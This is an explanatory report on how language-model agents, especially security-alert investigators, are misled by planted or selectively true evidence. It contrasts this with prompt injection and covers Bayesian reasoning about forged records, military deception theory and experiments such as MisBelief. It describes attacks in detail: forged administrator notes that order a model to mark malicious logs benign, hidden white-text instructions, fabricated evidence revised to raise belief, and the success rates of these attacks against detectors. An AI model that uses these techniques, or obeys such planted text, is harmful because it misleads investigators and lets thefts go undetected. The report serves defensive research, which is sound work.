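# How language models are misled by false or selective evidence that contains no instructions

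## What misleading evidence is, and how it differs from prompt injection

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help investigate computer incidents by reading logs, files and messages and judging whether suspicious activity was harmful. Misleading evidence is material that makes a false conclusion look true. Somebody may have fabricated it, or it may be true but selected in a way that supports the false conclusion. It contains no instructions, unlike prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that works as a command. Security researchers have studied prompt injection far more than misleading evidence.

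### An example incident

In an invented incident, a computer in a company's accounts department compresses the finance folder into one file at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning and sends it to an address outside the company. Monitoring software raises an alert, and an agent investigates. The agent finds a maintenance ticket, opened the previous afternoon, that lists backup work on that computer for the night. The program that compressed the folder ran as a scheduled job, with a name much like those of the company's other backup jobs. On Monday evening, somebody wrote in a staff chat channel that the finance backup was moving to a new storage provider.

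All of this may be true, in which case the alert is a false alarm. Alternatively, a thief may have written all three records before taking the files. The agent finds a ready-made benign explanation in the records, which is an account of suspicious activity in which nothing harmful happened. If that explanation is false, the ticket, the job name and the chat message are planted artifacts, which are records that someone left for an investigator to find and draw a wrong conclusion from.

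An agent here is a language model that chooses its own steps, such as searches and file reads, over several turns. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents work with little or no human oversight. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Agents often run on reasoning models, which lets them reason at length between searches.

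*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system that investigates alerts in several steps. A fixed query produces an overview of the network logs, with counts of events and the most frequent addresses. The model reads the alert and the overview, picks up to four prepared queries, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords for a search through plain-text logs. A second call to the model condenses the results into a summary. A third call receives only that summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. After the last of these verdicts, the loop runs once more. In the finance case, the ticket might therefore reach the third call only as a line in the summary about planned maintenance, which may omit who opened the ticket and from which account.

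Other agents choose their own searches. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents on the first stage of work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a company's systems. Each agent started from a single alert, searched a live log database, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to a human analyst. An analyst will look again at an escalated alert, but a dismissed one may get no further review, so a thief gains most from a false explanation that makes the alert look harmless.

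### What counts as misleading evidence

Selective evidence is harder to spot than fabricated evidence because every item can pass a fact-check. If the company really did move its other backups to a new provider that week, a thief can point to the genuine announcement without lying. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a real receipt that a suspect plants to build a false alibi. According to *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), a single true statement can mislead an agent.

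The share of the evidence that a suspect controls varies by case. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an outside attacker fills in many fields of an ordinary security log, including the web address requested, the browser name and the username tried at login. On a seized phone or laptop, the suspect may have written nearly everything, so Breitinger and colleagues treat all the evidence on it as adversarial. The finance case falls in between, because network equipment recorded the transfer but people typed the ticket, the job name and the chat message.

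The same wrong verdict can have other causes, such as honest error. If an administrator enters the wrong date in a ticket, the record is false, but nobody shaped it for an investigator. Unrelated mistakes are also unlikely to agree with one another the way the three records in the finance case do. Models make errors of their own too. Breitinger and colleagues cite benchmark results in which models reported files that the evidence did not contain.

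Missing data is another large source of error. Tsegai and colleagues ran the model GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to a multi-stage attack scenario, under five ways of organising the investigation. The agents wrongly dismissed an attack in 602 investigations, and in 211 of those their searches had returned no records at all. With a method called ReAct, in which each result guides the next step, agents dismissed 98.6% of attacks when every search came back empty and 30.3% when at least one returned something. This is only a correlation, since attacks that leave few findable records may differ in other ways. Nobody had planted anything in these cases, but the agents often took an empty search as support for closing the case, when it showed only that the search had found nothing. A test of misleading evidence therefore needs a run of the same case without the planted material, or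 it will count some dismissals like these as successful deception.

The input may also contain distractors, or noise, which have no bearing on the question. Logs are full of them. Of the 1,247 alerts just mentioned, 433 recorded successful logins to a mail server. Such records take time to read and may make something important harder to find, but they do not make a backup seem more likely than a theft.

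### Modification and injection

Breitinger and colleagues, who work in digital forensics, offer the most useful division for this report. They follow evidence through an examination and identify five techniques by asking at each step what a suspect who controls the evidence could achieve.

| Technique | What the suspect does | In the finance case |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Wipes evidence before anyone examines it | The record of the transfer is gone |
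| Hiding | Keeps a reader from finding it | The packed file is encrypted |
| Obstruction | Keeps a reader from processing all of it | The log exceeds the model's input limit and its end drops off |
| Modification | Alters or fabricates evidence, or puts genuine evidence in a false context | The ticket lists a backup that nobody ordered |
| Injection | Adds content that acts on the reader | A comment in the ticket orders AI reviewers to close the alert |

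Investigators knew the first four techniques before language models existed. Injection in the form of a written order is new, because earlier forensic software did not treat evidence as instructions. Modification corresponds closely to misleading evidence. The reader works normally but reaches a wrong conclusion because it believes a false claim, whereas in an injection it obeys an order written in the evidence. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test environment for AI security agents, separates its traps in a similar way: some try to make the agent follow an instruction, while others fabricate evidence or push the agent towards an incorrect hypothesis.

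The same edit to a piece of evidence can get different labels because its effect depends on the reader. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reader (fixed software tools, human examiners and models) and classify each piece of evidence separately for each. For example, a PDF might contain an instruction in white letters on a white page. A model that receives the extracted text may obey the instruction, so for the model it is an injection. An examiner who opens the page sees a blank space, so for the examiner it is a case of hiding.

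The hardest case to classify as either misleading evidence or prompt injection is a plain note such as "this file has been verified irrelevant". A human examiner reads it as a claim and can ask who verified the file. A model may do the same, or it may treat the note as an instruction to leave the file out. Nobody can fully predict which, because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Database software solved the equivalent problem with parameterized queries, which keep commands separate from data, but language models have no such separation.

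What the model does next gives some indication of whether it read the note as a claim or an instruction. If it records that someone marked the file as irrelevant and then looks for that person, it has treated the note as a claim. If it drops the file and moves on, it may have obeyed the note or just believed it, and a transcript will not always show which. Experimenters control the wording of the material but not how a model interprets it, so the cleanest tests of misleading evidence use material that contains no orders. Even these tests cannot rule out that a model sometimes took a statement as a command.

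Many published attacks combine a false claim with an order. In experiments by Pandey and Bhujang, a bare order to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to label a malicious log entry as benign. A forged administrator's note, which said the entry was on an approved list and told the reader to mark it benign, succeeded on 68% of malicious entries when the system had no defence. The false claim of authority evidently mattered, but the experiments cannot show how much it would have achieved without the order. Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The demonstration by Breitinger and colleagues with mislabelled photographs also combines a false claim with an order.

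Sources also disagree about what "prompt injection" means. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it by instructions in outside content, but an OpenAI guide for the public includes an email whose "misinformation" tricks a model into sharing bank statements. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) instead counts outside content as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whatever the wording. In one of the paper's cases, an agent must settle a refund according to the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states a total of $1,074.99. That false statement counts as an injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for the refund, a false reason would be misinformation but not an injection.

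This rule has a clear advantage for routine office tasks, where a company can specify which record is authoritative. It helps less in an investigation. In the finance case, nobody has told the agent which record to rely on to determine whether the transfer was legitimate, and a ticket system is normally a proper authority on planned maintenance. This report uses the distinction between believing and obeying because it still applies in investigations. Some of what Zhang and colleagues call injection therefore counts here as misleading evidence.

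### Why defences against instructions stay silent

The distinction matters in practice because many defences look for instructions, which misleading evidence does not contain. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improves one such defence, called known-answer detection. The detector instructs a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows, then appends the suspicious text. If the model does not repeat the word, the text probably contained a command that it followed instead. Liu and colleagues trained the second model to be unusually easy to hijack, which makes the detector more sensitive. It missed at most 7% of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

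The maintenance ticket would pass this test. It contains no instructions, so the second model would repeat the secret word and the detector would report the text as clean, whether or not the backup was real. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the user's, because the attacker can then rely on false data alone. A thief who plants a ticket is in this position, since the thief wants the agent to continue its investigation and get the answer wrong.

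Another defence, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish that text from instructions. Breitinger and colleagues report that this cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%. But a false ticket is already data, and marking it as data does not make the model less likely to believe it.

Zhang and colleagues measured this difference in 90 office, software and marketplace cases with five models. They kept the harmful outcome of each case fixed and varied what the planted text tried to change. Text aimed at the agent's objective ("Issue a refund of $1,074.99") succeeded in 15.0% of runs without a defence, and in 2.4% with a filter that detected and removed suspicious passages. The filter reduced the success rate of false statements about the current state of affairs ("The authorized refund total is $1,074.99") only from 18.6% to 12.1%, and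 that of false readings of a displayed value from 12.4% to 9.5%. When they checked the filter's removals for two of the models, they found that it had removed around four fifths of the texts aimed at the objective, but only about a third or less of the false states and readings.

These rates do not carry over to the finance case. Each agent in the study had a designated record that contradicted the planted text, and an investigator may have no such record. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The difference between the kinds of text is more durable. It persisted when the researchers rewrote the texts to evade detection.

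*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a better filter could close the gap. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether to pay depends on whether the head did approve it, and the email cannot prove that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. Two widely used injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. Rejecting every such claim would not solve the problem, because the agent would also reject the true ones. OpenAI similarly says that, against well-developed attacks, input filters face a task as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

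Deceptive evidence that a detector misses may still fail to mislead the model. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments containing the claim that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. But when the detector misses the evidence, the model has to rely on its own judgment. It may also get no warning from a knowledge conflict, which is a clash between training and input or between two parts of the input. For example, it may have learned nothing in training that contradicts a ticket about one company's backups.

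### What the experiments have to answer

To measure how often misleading evidence changes a model's conclusion, researchers need to test the model on the same case with and without the planted material. The case must also give a careful investigator some way to find the truth.

Settling on an explanation before considering enough evidence is called premature closure, and human examiners are prone to it too. Whether models settle sooner than people do is a separate question. An agent that stops investigating at the maintenance ticket has done badly by any standard, but we would have to compare it with people to know whether it did worse than the analyst it replaces.

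It remains unclear whether longer reasoning helps, or a prompt that asks for alternative explanations. With more reasoning, the agent in the finance case has more chances to consider who opened the ticket and whether the new storage provider exists. It also has more chances to combine the ticket, the job name and the chat message into a convincing story about a backup.

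## What a careful investigator should conclude from evidence that may be planted

An agent can reasonably consider a backup more likely after reading the maintenance ticket. Most maintenance tickets describe real maintenance, and an investigator who ignored them would be wrong more often. The ticket misleads the agent only if it makes the agent more confident in a backup than a careful reader would be, remembering that a thief may have written the ticket. We can calculate that reader's confidence using probability theory if we make some assumptions about how often such tickets appear in harmless cases and in thefts.

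### One ticket

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds. If a backup is three times as probable as a theft, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability of a backup is 75%. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, an introduction to probabilistic reasoning built around a television detective, gives the rule in this form:

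updated odds = likelihood ratio × initial odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a distractor has a ratio of 1. Diagnostic evidence has a ratio far from 1 in either direction. (The analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, makes a similar comparison without numbers, by scoring each item against every hypothesis.)

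Suppose that the agent in the finance case starts with even odds between a benign explanation and a theft. Suppose also that a ticket like this one exists in 80% of benign cases, since administrators sometimes forget to open one, and in 2% of thefts by coincidence, since real maintenance may fall on the same night. These figures are as invented as the incident. They give:

- likelihood ratio: 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40
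- updated odds: 40 × 1 = 40 to 1
- probability of a benign explanation: 40 ÷ 41 ≈ 98%

This calculation leaves out the thief who writes the ticket. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) shows how to include one. Each side of a case usually covers several explanations, and the probability of the evidence on that side is a weighted sum over them. Here the thefts divide into those in which the thief plants a ticket and those in which the thief does not. If 30% of thieves would plant one, and the agent always finds it, the figures become:

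- probability of the ticket given a theft: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314
- likelihood ratio: 0.80 ÷ 0.314 ≈ 2.5
- probability of a benign explanation: 2.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 72%

The ticket still favours a backup, but only weakly. On these assumptions, an agent is right to report 72% and wrong to report 98%, whether the ticket later proves to be forged or the backup proves to be real. An agent that reports 98% has in effect given zero weight to the possibility that a thief planted the ticket. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* points out that an explanation with zero weight drops out of the analysis.

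The agent has observed only a ticket that mentions someone ordering a backup, so it should update on the ticket rather than on the order. D'Agostini illustrates the general principle, that the strength of evidence depends on how people acquire it, with two kinds of box. One contains only white balls, and the other contains a single white ball among thirteen. If someone draws a white ball, this favours the all-white box by a likelihood ratio of 13. If a colleague draws the ball instead, and misreports its colour whenever a die shows a six, a report of "white" favours that box by a ratio of only 3.8.

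D'Agostini also derives a ceiling on a report's likelihood ratio, which holds however conclusive the reported fact would be. The ceiling is 1 divided by the "lie factor", which is the probability of receiving the report when its claim is false divided by the probability of receiving it when the claim is true. In the finance case, the lie factor is 0.314 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.39, so the ceiling is about 2.5. The ticket reaches this ceiling because the example treats a genuine backup order as settling the case. A longer or more detailed ticket would not raise the ceiling unless the details were harder for a thief to invent.

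### Three records that agree

The agent also found the scheduled job and the chat message. Suppose that each has the same figures as the ticket: 80% in benign cases, 2% by coincidence in thefts, and a 30% chance that a thief plants it. If the thief decided separately about each record, the agent could multiply the three ratios:

- combined likelihood ratio: 2.55 × 2.55 × 2.55 ≈ 16.5
- probability of a benign explanation: 16.5 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 94%

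But a thief who wants to fake a backup has good reason to plant a complete story. Suppose that 30% of thieves plant all three records and the rest plant none:

- probability of all three given a benign case: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.512
- probability of all three given a theft: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.300
- combined likelihood ratio: 0.512 ÷ 0.300 ≈ 1.7
- probability of a benign explanation: 1.7 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 63%

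The three records together are weaker evidence for a backup than the ticket was alone. Someone making a genuine backup leaves all three only about half the time, because people forget some of them, but a thief who plants them always leaves all three. With six such records instead of three, the probability of a benign explanation would fall to about 47%, and having the complete set would count slightly against the backup.

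This decline depends on the assumption that a real backup leaves each record independently of the others. A well-run company may have a procedure that produces all of them or none. If so, the benign figure stays at 0.80, the ratio is about 2.7 and the probability is 73%, almost the same as for the ticket alone. The two extra records add little in either case, but an agent that multiplied the ratios would have raised its confidence from 72% to 94%.

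Gunn and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed a similar effect in police line-ups. They assumed even odds of guilt and, based on earlier experiments, that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a small chance that the line-up was biased, so that each witness would choose the suspect, guilty or not, with 90% probability. With a 1% chance of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, ten agreeing witnesses were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a unanimous vote to convict in a capital case led to acquittal.

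An accidentally biased line-up affects guilty and innocent suspects alike, so in the line-up model long runs of agreement bring the probability of guilt back towards even odds. But people plant evidence only when they have something to hide, so in the finance case a long enough run of perfect agreement can push the probability of a backup below its starting point.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which discusses false positives in AI-assisted science, argues that positive results are correlated when they share a model, a shortcut or a source of contamination. Many such results carry only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent ones, and the total evidence levels off as more are added.

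Agreement can still be useful evidence. In D'Agostini's box example, a second colleague who also reports a white ball raises the probability that the first told the truth from 85% to 95%, because each rolls a separate die. D'Agostini also argues that ten weak items can be better than one that looks overwhelming. The possibility of fraud limits the strong item to the ceiling described above but has little effect on each weak one. This argument requires that the ten items could be false independently of one another, which is not true of records that one person could have written.

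The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many separately controlled sources agree. The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls the deceiver's side of this problem "Jones' dilemma". Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels for checking the real situation, but the target is more likely to believe the story when the deceiver manipulates more of those channels. In the finance case, a thief might have access to the ticket system but not to the chat. If only 10% of thieves could plant all three records, the probability of a benign explanation would be 84% instead of 63%. Access permissions are therefore evidence too, and an agent can often look them up.

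A check that the thief can't tamper with gives much stronger evidence than another matching record. Suppose the agent has only the ticket and phones the manager responsible for backups to ask whether the transfer was planned. Suppose the manager would confirm it in 80% of benign cases and, through a mix-up, in 2% of thefts. A confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.02, or 40, and raises the probability of a benign explanation from 72% to 99%. If the manager does not confirm the transfer, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.98, and the probability drops to 34%.

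### If nobody knows how often thieves plant evidence

Much of the argument depends on the 30% figure, which is made up. No survey of thieves exists that could supply a real one. Forensic guidance gives this objection some support. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) quotes reporting guidance under which likelihood ratios are the only accepted measure of the strength of findings. Under the same guidance, a practitioner who lacks the knowledge to assign a ratio cannot properly evaluate the findings. On a strict reading, an investigator who does not know the planting rate should not say how strong the ticket is as evidence.

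However, under the guidance, practitioners should report the ratio's order of magnitude, not an exact value, and a range of planting rates is often enough to estimate that. The table shows the probability of a benign explanation at different planting rates, with the other assumptions held fixed.

| Thieves who would plant | Ticket alone | Three records, planted together or not at all | Three records, treated as independent |
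|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 87% | 84% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 72% | 63% | 94% |
| 50% | 61% | 51% | 79% |
| 80% | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 100% | 44% | 34% | 34% |

An investigator who knows only that between 10% and 50% of thieves would plant a ticket can still put the ticket's ratio between about 1.6 and 6.8, which rules out a ratio of 40. A decision may not require a more exact rate. Suppose that dismissing a real theft is twenty times as bad as escalating a harmless alert. The investigator should then dismiss the alert only if a benign explanation is more than twenty times as probable as theft. Starting from even odds, the ticket alone justifies dismissal only if fewer than about 2% of thieves would plant one. An investigator who can't narrow the range of 10% to 50% can still be confident that the rate is above 2%, and so should not dismiss the alert on the ticket alone.

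An agent can also make the opposite error and treat every convenient record as proof of guilt. The bottom row shows that even if every thief planted a ticket, finding one would lower the probability of a benign explanation only from 50% to 44%. The possibility of planting can make a ticket nearly useless as evidence, but on these figures it cannot make the ticket strong evidence of theft. The U.S. Army manual describes a similar historical case. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying attack plans for Holland and Belgium made a forced landing in Belgium. The plans were real, but the Belgian authorities took them for a deception because they could not believe that the Germans would be so careless.

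A range for how often thieves plant tickets can become too low if it is based on past cases, because more thieves will plant them if they learn that agents dismiss alerts when they find a ticket. The coincidence rate and the share of backups with proper tickets are more stable because they depend on the company's own habits, and the company can estimate both from its records.

### Deception that confuses and deception that misleads

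So far the thief has wanted the agent to believe one false story, but a deceiver may also gain by leaving the investigator unsure. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a Naval Postgraduate School collection prepared for the CIA, distinguishes these two aims. Ambiguity-increasing, or "A-type", deception confuses the target about what to believe. Misleading, or "M-type", deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong alternative attractive.

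Their examples come from the Second World War. Plan Bodyguard, which supported the Normandy landings, included threats to invade Scandinavia, France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Some were more plausible than others, but together they made the German command consider many possibilities and helped keep forces in Norway and the Balkans. Fortitude South, a misleading deception, presented the Normandy landings as a prelude to a larger landing at the Pas de Calais, and strong German forces waited there for six weeks after D-Day.

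Daniel and colleagues place misleading deception and ambiguity-increasing deception at opposite ends of a continuum. At one end the target is confident but wrong, and at the other "all looks equally likely" to the target. They add that a misleading deception often moves towards the ambiguous end when the target resists the false story or delays a decision. How a deception is classified also depends on whether one goes by the deceiver's intention or the effect on the target.

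Current American military doctrine still distinguishes deception that increases ambiguity from deception that misleads. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) lists delay, paralysis and diverted forces as the expected effects of ambiguity-increasing deception. Misleading deception, which it also calls "ambiguity-decreasing", is meant to make the target certain of something false. Both the Marine Corps and the U.S. Army describe the misleading kind as harder to plan, because the deceiver must know a lot about how the target processes information. According to the Army manual, confusion usually works on indecisive, cautious decision makers, while a single false story often works on strong-minded ones who accept more risk.

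Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of hypotheses, so it can express a position on the continuum as a number. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the hypotheses, where p is the probability of each, and its unit is the bit. Suppose the agent in the finance case is considering four explanations: a backup, an employee copying files to work at home, theft by an employee, and theft by an outsider.

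- All four equally likely: 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four hypotheses.
- 90% on the backup and 3.3% on each of the others: 0.9 × 0.152 + 3 × 0.033 × 4.91 ≈ 0.63 bits.

Successful ambiguity-increasing deception keeps entropy near 2 bits, and successful misleading deception lowers it. But an agent that is 90% sure of the correct explanation has the same entropy, 0.63 bits, as the misled agent, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by entropy alone. They also need to know the true explanation and calculate log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave it. Lower scores are better. If an outsider stole the files, the undecided agent scores 2 bits, the misled agent scores 4.9, and an agent 90% sure of the outsider scores 0.15.

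### Predicted effects on an automated investigator

An agent that cannot tell what happened can search further or pass the case to a human, which is sensible in most situations. William Reese's essay on game theory in the collection by Daniel and colleagues concludes that a target who doubts a message should normally postpone the choice if the situation has a good chance of becoming clearer in time. Ambiguity-increasing deception exploits this policy. It should make an agent run more searches, take longer, cost more and escalate more alerts. In a system like that of Eilertsen and colleagues, which allows only one extra round of investigation, it should mainly produce verdicts of "uncertain".

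That result may be harmless or even correct for a single alert. But a thief whose transfer has already finished gains hours while the case waits for an analyst, and many confusing alerts can fill the analysts' queue. To detect these harms, a test has to record the number of searches, the time to a verdict and the escalation rate, and include harmless cases as well as thefts. An agent that escalates every case never dismisses a theft, so a test that counts only wrongly dismissed thefts could show no effect or even an apparent improvement.

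Misleading deception should produce the opposite pattern, a confident dismissal that may come sooner than usual. The transcript may show no sign of trouble. Researchers can detect this deception by measuring how much the planted material raises the share of real thefts that the agent dismisses. The agent's stated confidence also matters, because it shows whether the ticket moved the agent from 50% to 72% or to 98%. A researcher who tracked only expressed uncertainty would see it fall and might conclude that the planted ticket had helped.

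The starting odds make the misleading kind more dangerous in routine work. In the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, the odds were about 4.5 to 1 in favour of a harmless explanation before the agent read anything. Multiplying those odds by the ticket's ratio of 2.5 gives a 92% probability of a harmless explanation. A thief who fakes a backup supports what the agent already had reason to believe, and the U.S. Army manual advises planners that maintaining a target's existing belief is generally easier than changing it. An agent can therefore reason without error and still come close to dismissing a theft. Whether it does dismiss the theft depends on the threshold its operators set for escalation. A low threshold guards against a single false story but makes it easier for an attacker to waste analysts' time, and a high one does the reverse.

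## Experiments with fabricated documents and selected true facts

In the simplest test of misleading evidence, researchers give a model all the evidence at once and ask for a verdict. Because the model runs no searches, they can change one document, keep everything else the same and compare the answers. Most of these experiments use general knowledge or news, so the model may have learned in training whether the evidence is true.

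### When the input contradicts the model's memory

Suppose a model learned in training that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, and a document in its prompt names somebody else. In this knowledge conflict, the model can keep the answer it learned, adopt the document's answer or point out the disagreement. (If two documents in the prompt disagree with each other, a model can notice the problem without remembering the facts.)

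Two early studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models accept false passages. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong name, and about 47% of the time models kept the answer they had learned. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models adopted that answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites these figures and attributes the gap to how coherent the passages were. A model can detect a swapped name because the rest of the passage still contains details that fit the original person, such as a birthplace or a list of other films. A passage written from scratch to support the wrong answer doesn't contain these conflicting details.

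If this explanation is right, a planted artifact made by editing a genuine record should be easier to detect than one written from scratch. However, Jeripity Venkata did not give the same models both kinds of passage to test this. The two early studies also used different generations of models, which may explain some of the gap.

The paper argues more broadly that experiments disagree because they put models in different situations. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and gave them a one-sentence document asserting a wrong answer.

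- **Document alone.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time.
- **Document after the model's own answer.** When the model had already answered in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to dislodge: Claude gave way on 95.3% of questions about the least-known subjects and 71.7% of those about the best-known.
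- **Document with an instruction about which source to use.** On 100 of the questions, an instruction to rely on its own knowledge cut the rate to 7.6% for Claude and 6.1% for GPT-5.5, but only to 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. When the instruction was to use only the document, all five models adopted the wrong answer almost every time.

The instruction mattered more than anything else in the study. People who give a model a document usually want the model to use it, so adopting the document's answer is not always a mistake. Claude also answered only 52% of the questions correctly without a document, so the document often had no correct answer to replace.

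*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a lecture on one research group's studies, gives a reason for caution about such rates. The group compared constructed test sets with documents that people would really retrieve to check a claim. Direct knowledge conflicts were rare in the real documents, and the constructed sets exaggerated their effect. Models made more use of assertive, direct text, while references to outside sources made little difference. Another of the group's experiments found that models gave up unchanging facts more easily than facts that change often, so knowing a stable fact well does not guarantee that a model will keep to it.

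### Fabricated support for false news

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MisBelief, a test built from 1,600 news articles on eight subjects, including health, sport, politics and crime. GPT-4.1 wrote three false claims for each article, 4,800 in all. Easy claims contain obvious errors, medium claims mix accurate and inaccurate details, and hard claims stay close to the article but distort it subtly. GPT-4.1 then wrote three short pieces of supporting evidence for each claim and revised them over several rounds to make them more credible.

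One of the false claims is that a solar eclipse will disrupt phone signals across Latin America. The first draft of the evidence is a comment from a surprised social media user. After three rounds of revision, the evidence describes a television segment in which a Chilean broadcaster interviews astronomers about the disruption. A model without search cannot check whether the segment exists.

The model under test reads the claim and the evidence and gives a belief score from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The table shows average scores. "Revised" evidence has gone through three rounds of revision.

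| Model | Easy claims, no evidence | Easy claims, revised evidence | Hard claims, no evidence | Hard claims, first drafts | Hard claims, revised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 | 2.86 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.42 | 3.13 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.19 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
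| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 1.28 | 3.00 | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 1.38 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues count these as seven models, although two are the same model in different modes. The revised evidence raised belief scores by an average of 93.0% across all seven and all three difficulty levels. That percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. GPT-5's score on hard claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, an increase of 102%, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would give an increase of 210%. The change is clearer when expressed as about two points out of a possible four. GPT-5 gave a score of 4 or 5 to about 5% of hard claims without evidence and to about 74% with the revised evidence.

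The quality of the evidence made a large difference. First drafts of it had little effect and lowered GPT-5's average on hard claims, so weak support can make a model less likely to accept a claim than no support. A single revised piece raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%, and further pieces added less. Scores may have levelled off simply because the scale ends at 5, though a careful reader would also give little extra weight to a second and third piece that the same person could have written.

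Wan and colleagues repeated the test on 250 false claims from 16 collections of real misinformation, and GPT-5's average rose from 1.65 to 3.02. The effect is therefore not limited to claims that GPT-4.1 invented.

The researchers also tested whether the evidence changed the advice that models give. They built 800 requests for advice related to the claims, all from cases in which the evidence had already persuaded GPT-5 to accept a false claim. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 29% of the requests and Qwen2.5-72B in 37.6%, so GPT-5's practical advice usually stayed much the same even after it had accepted the claim. Because the researchers selected cases this way, the figures don't show how often false evidence changes advice in general.

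The main weakness of MisBelief is that every claim in it is false. Models are asked whether they believe the claim "based on the provided evidence", but a model that always answered 1 would get a perfect result without reading anything. MisBelief also can't show whether models are too easily persuaded, because that requires knowing how far equally credible evidence moves them when the claim is true. If GPT-5 moved two points for both true and false claims, it would be unable to tell fabricated evidence from honest evidence. If it moved three points for true claims and two for false ones, it would be showing some useful discrimination.

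People may not do much better with the same material. Two misinformation experts rated 200 pieces of the evidence without looking anything up and found 89.5% at least moderately credible. The models' scores measure how much the evidence changed their belief in the claims, but nobody measured this for the experts.

### One comparison between reasoning and no reasoning

Wan and colleagues report that reasoning makes models more susceptible. They base this on Qwen-turbo, whose scores under revised evidence were 23.1% higher with reasoning switched on. The comparison is fair, since nothing else about the model changed, but it covers only one model. GPT-5, which was also built to reason before it answers, gave lower scores than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo at every difficulty level.

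Alternatively, reasoning may have made Qwen-turbo respond more strongly to cues in its input, whether they favoured belief or doubt. With no evidence, the model was slightly more sceptical with reasoning than without it (1.28 against 1.38 on easy claims). When the researchers placed a warning before the evidence, the reasoning version's score fell further than that of any other model they tested with the warning, from 4.05 to 2.71 on hard claims. They did not test the warning with reasoning switched off, so this interpretation is a guess.

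The claim that larger models are more susceptible is weaker. Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B, but it also started higher. On hard claims, the larger model's score rose by 1.29 points and the smaller one's by 1.79.

### A defence that looks for deceptive intent

Fact-checking each piece of evidence does not help much if the evidence is hard to disprove. Wan and colleagues therefore tried a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model, the analyst, reads the claim and a piece of evidence, explains how the evidence might change people's beliefs, and writes a warning if needed. The model being protected sees the warning before the evidence.

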